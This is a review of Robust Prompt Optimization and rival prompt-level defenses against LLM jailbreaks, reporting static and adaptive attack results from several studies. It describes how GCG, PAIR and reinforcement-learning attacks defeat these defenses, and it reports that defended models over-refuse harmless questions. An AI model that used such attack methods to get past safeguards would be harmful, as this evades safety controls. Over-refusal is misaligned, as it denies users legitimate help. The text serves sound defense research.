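The two versions of the paper also differ on how well a suffix withstands an attack that targets it. In the preprint's adaptive test, the attacker did not know which suffix the operator was using. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could break a given suffix, but reported that the attack did not carry over to other suffixes. This suggests that an operator could optimize many suffixes, keep them secret and switch between them, so that an attacker who broke one would have to start again with the next.

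Keeping the suffix secret would make GCG harder to use, because the attacker needs the exact text of the prompt to compute useful gradients. It would do less against PAIR, which needs only the model's answers. An attacker could also run RPO on an open model to produce many suffixes, then search for one GCG string that defeats them all. Zou and colleagues had used the same method to make strings transfer between models. An operator may also be unable to keep the suffix secret for long, since models sometimes mention it in their replies.

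In the NeurIPS version, Zhou and colleagues also test attackers who have access to the suffix. They ran 500 steps of GCG with the suffix in place, and the attack succeeded on 1% of requests to Vicuna and none to Llama-2. Adaptive PAIR succeeded on 20% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 16% in the static test, and none to Llama-2. The researchers report that PAIR could get the defended model to answer affirmatively, but that these answers were harmless or irrelevant.

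The Vicuna result is more informative than the Llama-2 result. Without a defense, GCG succeeded 58% of the time on Vicuna but only 2% of the time on Llama-2, so its failure against the defended Llama-2 is almost no evidence that the suffix works. It is unclear why the preprint's suffixes could be broken and this one could not. The later suffix may be better because it was optimized against new GCG prompts every 50 steps. The attack may also have been too weak. Its 500 steps are GCG's default for an undefended model, and an attacker who meets resistance can run the search for longer, start it several times, or aim at a different opening for the answer.

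Zhou and colleagues present RPO as the best defense under adaptive attack too, but they adapted the attacks to only one of its competitors, the perplexity filter. Against that filter, they used the variant of GCG that also keeps perplexity low, which raised the attack success rate on Vicuna from 1% to 14%. They considered SmoothLLM and rephrasing too awkward to attack this way, so they used the ordinary attacks. The attack success rates for those two defenses are therefore the same as in the static test, and a tailored attack might well raise them.

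### The cost to ordinary users

RPO adds 20 tokens to each message, which takes very little computation compared with SmoothLLM's repeated runs of the model. But the suffix also lowered benchmark scores. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Vicuna fell from 6.57 to 5.96 and GPT-3.5 from 8.32 to 7.81. GPT-4 lost only 0.12 points (9.32 to 9.20) and Llama-2-7B 0.13. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most two percentage points. As in the preprint, GPT-4 seems better than Vicuna at ignoring the extra text.

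Sometimes a model treats the suffix as part of the question. One model, asked why cats rub against people's legs, first said that the end of the message seemed to contain a typo or some confusion. It then gave a good answer about scent glands and invited the user to clarify the confusing part. Zhou and colleagues found that this happens mainly with short messages. They suggest adding the suffix only to longer ones, reasoning that stronger attacks also make the prompt longer. An operator who did this would be relying on the model alone to refuse short harmful requests, which is reasonable for Llama-2 but risky for Starling. For later work, they also suggest searching for suffixes that make sense to a reader.

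MT-Bench and MMLU are also weak tests for unnecessary refusals, because neither focuses on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

Newer models have long since replaced all those tested, so the percentages don't show how a suffix would perform on a current model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that RPO does not cover models that handle images, language models that act as agents, or failures such as deception and writing malicious code. They also acknowledge that the suffix usually falls short of full robustness and that publishing it might encourage stronger attacks. In the earlier preprint, they wrote that they expected attacks to improve and RPO to be broken.

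## Independent tests, rival defensive prompts and stronger attacks, 2024 to 2026

Much of the independent evidence about RPO comes from researchers who compared it with their own newer defenses. Several of them also optimized a prompt, but tried to fix two apparent weaknesses in RPO: its search does not account for harmless questions, and its suffix stays the same whatever the user writes.

### Prompts optimized for helpfulness as well

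Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), which Mo et al. introduced in February 2024, uses the same kind of token search as GCG and RPO but works on two strings in turn. An attack string *a* of 20 tokens follows the harmful request, and a defensive prefix *d* of 15 tokens precedes it. In each round, the algorithm first changes *a* to make a harmful answer more likely. It then changes *d* to reduce

$$\alpha\,\bigl[-\log p(y_b\mid d\Vert x_b)\bigr]+(1-\alpha)\,\bigl[-\log p(y'\mid d\Vert\hat{x}\Vert a)\bigr],$$

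where *x̂* is a harmful request and *y*′ a refusal, *x<sub>b</sub>* is a harmless question and *y<sub>b</sub>* a good answer to it, and α sets the weight of helpfulness. The second bracket is RPO's safe loss with the defensive text in front. The first bracket is new. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a replacement token raises the probability of a refusal from 0.30 to 0.60 but lowers that of the good answer from 0.50 to 0.20. The safe loss falls by 0.69 and the loss on the harmless question rises by 0.92. RPO would accept this token, while PAT with α = 0.5 would reject it.

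Mo et al. used 25 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 questions that people had typed into Bing. The defense reduced the average success rate of five static attacks from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B, and scores on MT-Bench rose slightly. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often, on 18 to 37% of requests to the defended Vicuna and 9 to 15% of those to the defended Llama-2, but these rates were still well below those without a defense.

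In *Defensive Prompt Patch*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted a suffix that people could read. Their method, DPP, starts from a human-written sentence, has GPT-4 produce variants, and then evolves them with a genetic algorithm that swaps in synonyms, exchanges parts of sentences and asks GPT-4 for further revisions. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of two log probabilities, one for refusing a harmful request and one for answering a harmless one. Helpfulness had ten times the weight of refusal on Llama-2, while refusal had ten times the weight of helpfulness on Mistral-7B, a model with less safety training.

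The winning suffix for Llama-2 was "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." It doesn't mention safety, yet with it the average success rate of six static attacks fell from 51.5% to 3.8%. Perhaps many replayed jailbreaks are so fragile that almost any extra sentence disrupts them. The suffix for Mistral tells the model to apologize, but only if the question concerns "defective components". It reduced the average from 98.5% to 2.0% in the static test, but adaptive attacks succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, and PAIR and TAP each succeeded about 84% of the time.

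### Defenses that change with the input

Two later methods do not use a fixed string. In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) insert a vector into the model's internal computation instead of adding text to the prompt. A language model processes its input in successive layers, each of which represents every token as a vector, or list of numbers. The researchers first find the layer where the representations of harmful and harmless prompts differ most. A small neural network takes that layer's vector for the last token in the prompt and computes one extra vector, which the next layer processes as if it belonged to an additional token. The researchers train only this small network, so that its vectors lead the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally.

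The vector depends on the message, which seems to matter a great deal. When Obidov and colleagues trained a single fixed vector on the same data, attacks on Vicuna-13B succeeded 47.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the message-dependent one. The method requires access to the model's internals during every reply, so an operator who rents a closed model can't use it, whereas anyone can append RPO's suffix. Obidov and colleagues report no attack optimized against their defense.

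*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defense against attacks such as PAIR, which send one revised prompt after another. A small language model rewrites every message before the main model receives it. This rewriter is first trained to recover the plain harmful request from its disguised version. Reinforcement learning then favors rewrites that lead the main model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. The rewriter keeps learning while in use. Whenever the main model refuses a message, the system treats the message as harmful and adjusts the rewriter to make that refusal more likely, so that a slightly altered second attempt should fail too.

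A long run of similar attacks could push the rewriter too far in one direction. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each update *g* into a part *g*<sub>∥</sub> that points the same way as the average of recent updates and a part *g*<sub>⊥</sub> at right angles to it, and apply

$$g'=\lambda\,g_{\parallel}+g_{\perp},\qquad\lambda=0.01.$$

Only a hundredth of the repeated part remains. In one test, AutoDAN succeeded 67% of the time without a defense, 40% with the trained rewriter and 23% when the rewriter kept learning. A possible weakness is that the system also treats a mistaken refusal of a harmless question as evidence of harm, although it rehearses old harmless examples to limit the damage.

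### How RPO did in its competitors' tests

Xiong and colleagues tested the suffixes that Zhou and colleagues had released with their code. On Llama-2-7B, RPO cut the average success rate of six static attacks from 51.5% to 16.8%. A self-reminder cut it to 6.3% and goal prioritization to 10.0%, but both made the model much less useful. Its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions was 81.4% without a defense, 79.2% with RPO, 64.8% with the self-reminder and 34.3% with goal prioritization.

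Almost half of RPO's improvement came from blocking one attack, which encodes the request in Base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and symbols. RPO cut this attack's success rate from 99% to zero. However, a keyword matcher judged the replies, and a model as small as Llama-2-7B probably can't decode Base64 reliably, so many of the original "successes" may have been confused replies that contained no refusal phrase. Without this attack, RPO reduces the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 20.2%.

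Keyword matching can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal. For three of the attacks, the list of refusal phrases included "never", "illegal" and "is not", which could all easily occur in a harmful answer. (The printed rule counts replies with a refusal phrase as jailbroken, which is presumably a misprint.) The figures are therefore rough, but the fall in GCG's success rate from 55% to 19% is broadly in line with the fall from 31.9% to 6.7% that Zhou and colleagues measured on HarmBench with a better judge.

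The results on Starling-7B are much harder to reconcile with the RPO preprint, which reported that the average success rate of 20 unfamiliar jailbreaks fell from 84% to 8.66%. Xiong and colleagues found that AutoDAN's success rate fell only from 99% to 98% and GCG's from 100% to 78%, even though GCG was one of the attacks used to optimize the suffix. The choice of judge might explain part of the gap, since Starling answers many harmful requests without any jailbreak and may ramble when it does, but it can hardly explain all of it.

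Xiong and colleagues then adapted four attacks to each defense, which Zhou and colleagues had not done for most of RPO's competitors. This table shows the attacks' success rates on Llama-2-7B, in percent. The "catastrophic" attack varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, without changing the prompt.

| Defense | In-context attack | Catastrophic | GCG | AutoDAN | Average |
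|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 41 | 26.3 | 21 | 8 | 24.1 |
| Goal prioritization | 66 | 0.3 | 19 | 53 | 34.6 |
| RPO | 36 | 65.3 | 92 | 17 | 52.6 |
| DPP | 16 | 24.7 | 12 | 11 | 15.9 |

RPO had the worst average, mainly because of GCG and the catastrophic attack. The other two attacks were slightly less effective against RPO in the adaptive test than in the static one.

The 92% for GCG does not necessarily contradict the NeurIPS version, in which adaptive GCG never succeeded against Llama-2 with RPO, because the two tests differ in important ways. Undefended Llama-2 was far more vulnerable to GCG in this test (55%) than in the NeurIPS one (2%). Xiong and colleagues also probably tested the preprint's suffixes, since Starling appears only in the preprint. Zhou and colleagues had already conceded that an attacker could break any one of those suffixes.

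Oddly, though, GCG did better with the defense than without it. Putting a computed attack string next to a computed defensive string may produce a lot of nonsense, which a keyword judge counts as success. Under the same judge, attack success rates were far lower for the readable defenses, so either RPO was really much weaker or it produced much more nonsense.

Xiong and colleagues also compared positions by evolving three DPP prompts to go before the user's message and three to go after it. On average, static GCG succeeded 13% of the time against the prefixes and 6% against the suffixes, while adaptive GCG succeeded 57% of the time against the prefixes and 15% against the suffixes. A likely reason is that a defensive prefix leaves the attacker's string directly before the model's answer. These results support RPO's choice of a suffix, but position alone can't decide the outcome, because PAT's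 prefix held adaptive GCG to 12% on the same model and RPO's suffix did not.

Developers have an interest in their own method winning, and both PAT and DPP did better in their developers' tests than in other researchers' tests. With PAT, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on Vicuna-7B in its developers' tests, but 21.3% of the time on Vicuna-13B in tests by Obidov and colleagues. DPP cut PAIR's success rate to 4% in its own paper, while Kaneko and colleagues found that it cut the rate only from 69% to 61%. The models and attacks differ, so these results don't prove bias, but they give some reason to take the possibility seriously.

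### Comparisons published in 2026

Obidov and colleagues included RPO in tests with nine attacks on five models. They apparently trained the older defenses on their own set of 50 jailbreaks too, in which case the results are for newly optimized suffixes. In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared RPO with SENTINEL, a defense that checks the answer as the model writes it, identifies which parts of the prompt it responds to, and stops the answer if those parts look harmful. They used seven attacks and HarmBench's judge.

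The table below gives the average success rate across all attacks without and with RPO, and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model refused or failed to answer helpfully. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Model | Attack success | Harmless questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obidov and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 9.6 → 3.5 | 30.6 → 30.0 |
| Obidov and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 6.8 → 2.6 | 5.6 → 29.4 |
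| Obidov and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | 35.4 → 3.0 | 9.1 → 88.2 |
| Obidov and colleagues | DeepSeek-7B | 59.5 → 58.0 | 8.6 → 2.4 |
| Obidov and colleagues | OpenChat-3.5 | 71.2 → 71.4 | 3.6 → 10.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 22.4 → 4.2 | 15.8 → 23.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 54.4 → 10.9 | 5.3 → 32.4 |

In the test by Chen and colleagues, RPO's 20-token suffix greatly reduced attack success on Llama-2 and Vicuna. GCG's success rate fell from 44% to 7.3% on Llama-2 and from 81.7% to 20% on Vicuna, and AutoDAN's fell from 84.7% to 10% on Vicuna. SENTINEL had lower average attack success rates on both models, at 2.4% and 4.4%, but on Llama-2 it refused more harmless questions than RPO did (34.0%).

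RPO made almost no difference on DeepSeek and OpenChat. This fits the explanation that a suffix mostly strengthens refusals the model has already learned. It also makes the failure on Starling more believable, since Starling's developers trained it from an earlier version of OpenChat. Vicuna fits the explanation less well, because it also had little safety training, yet RPO reduced successful attacks on it in both studies.

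The last column suggests that RPO stopped jailbreaks by making the model refuse most requests. With RPO, Vicuna-13B gave a helpful answer to only 11.8% of the harmless questions, one of which came from a student who wanted help with an apology after having "bombed" a test. A suffix that makes a model refuse nearly everything will also stop nearly every jailbreak, and RPO's objective does not discourage this.

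Obidov and colleagues also report that RPO cut Vicuna's MMLU score from 54.7% to 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Zhou and colleagues had found losses of at most two points. Obidov and colleagues also found that PAT lowered Vicuna's score by 14 points, although Mo et al. had measured almost no loss on a smaller Vicuna, so something in how Obidov and colleagues ran or scored MMLU may have penalized any added text. The increase in refusals is harder to attribute to the test setup, because Chen and colleagues also saw an increase, though a smaller one, on Vicuna-7B with a different set of questions.

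### Attackers with large budgets

Unlike these comparisons, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested RPO against an attacker who put heavy effort into breaking it. The 14 researchers, several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses, including RPO, with methods chosen and tuned for each one. They did not limit computing power to make the attacks realistic. Most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

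On HarmBench, an attack based on reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and a gradient-based attack succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers checked by hand that the successful attacks did not merely exploit the scoring, so the doubts about keyword matching don't apply. They had no rival defense to promote, though they set out to show that existing evaluations were too weak.

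They also found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked against the prompt-level defenses they tested and the kinds that worked against the same models undefended. This is perhaps worse for RPO than the percentages, because attackers apparently needed only a good jailbreak. If they had needed a special string to cancel the suffix, an operator might have been able to detect the string or change the suffix.

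RPO's developers had tried to avoid this outcome by renewing the attacks while they optimized the suffix. Nasr and colleagues note that, in image recognition, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it optimizes attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used there. RPO broadly followed this approach, but it renewed the attacks only about ten times in 500 steps, and those attacks were much weaker than the ones it later faced.

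More frequent renewal would probably help, but it may not be enough. PAT changes its attack string in each of its 100 rounds, and adaptive GCG still succeeded on 23% of requests to Vicuna-7B. PAT's attack string is also weak because it must work for all 25 harmful requests, while a real attacker can write a separate jailbreak for each.

The defender also has very little to adjust. RPO's suffix is 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, or about 300 bits of information, and it has to work against every disguise that fits into the model's input. Adversarial training of an image classifier can change all of its weights, and so change what it recognizes. RPO leaves the weights fixed, and if the model doesn't recognize a disguised request as harmful, there may be no short string that makes it refuse that request and still answer ordinary ones. Retraining doesn't guarantee robustness either, since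 Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench against Circuit Breakers, which changes the weights by training on a prepared set of attacks.

### Replies to the criticism

Zhou and colleagues never promised that a suffix would stop every attack, and in the preprint they expected someone to break RPO, so it would be unfair to treat the 98% as a scandal. But they also called RPO universally effective based on their HarmBench results, and later tests contradicted that claim.

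Another reply, from Mo et al., is that robustness against an attacker who knows everything about the system is too demanding a standard to be practical. They would rather test defenses whose key parts stay hidden. Jain et al. made much the same argument in 2023. But secrecy offers little protection against an attack that can learn from the model's answers, such as one using reinforcement learning. Nasr et al. answer that a test should measure the defense's strength rather than the attacker's lack of resources, and that a few days of computing on ordinary hardware is not a serious barrier.

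The operator could also optimize a new suffix, at little cost, whenever an attack becomes known. This would work well against strings computed for a particular suffix. It would probably do little against the attacks Nasr and colleagues describe, since prompts that resemble ordinary jailbreaks of the undefended model do not obviously depend on the old suffix. None of these studies tested a rotating set of suffixes against a strong attacker.

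The most persuasive argument for RPO is that many attackers make little effort. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a website does not train an attack model first, and the static tests of 2024 and 2026 show that a suffix can stop a good share of copied prompts on some models with very little extra computation. Nasr and colleagues similarly call filters that screen prompts useful but limited. An operator would still have to test the suffix on the model it is meant to protect, because on OpenChat it would have stopped no more attacks than leaving the prompt unchanged, and it would have added refusals of harmless questions.
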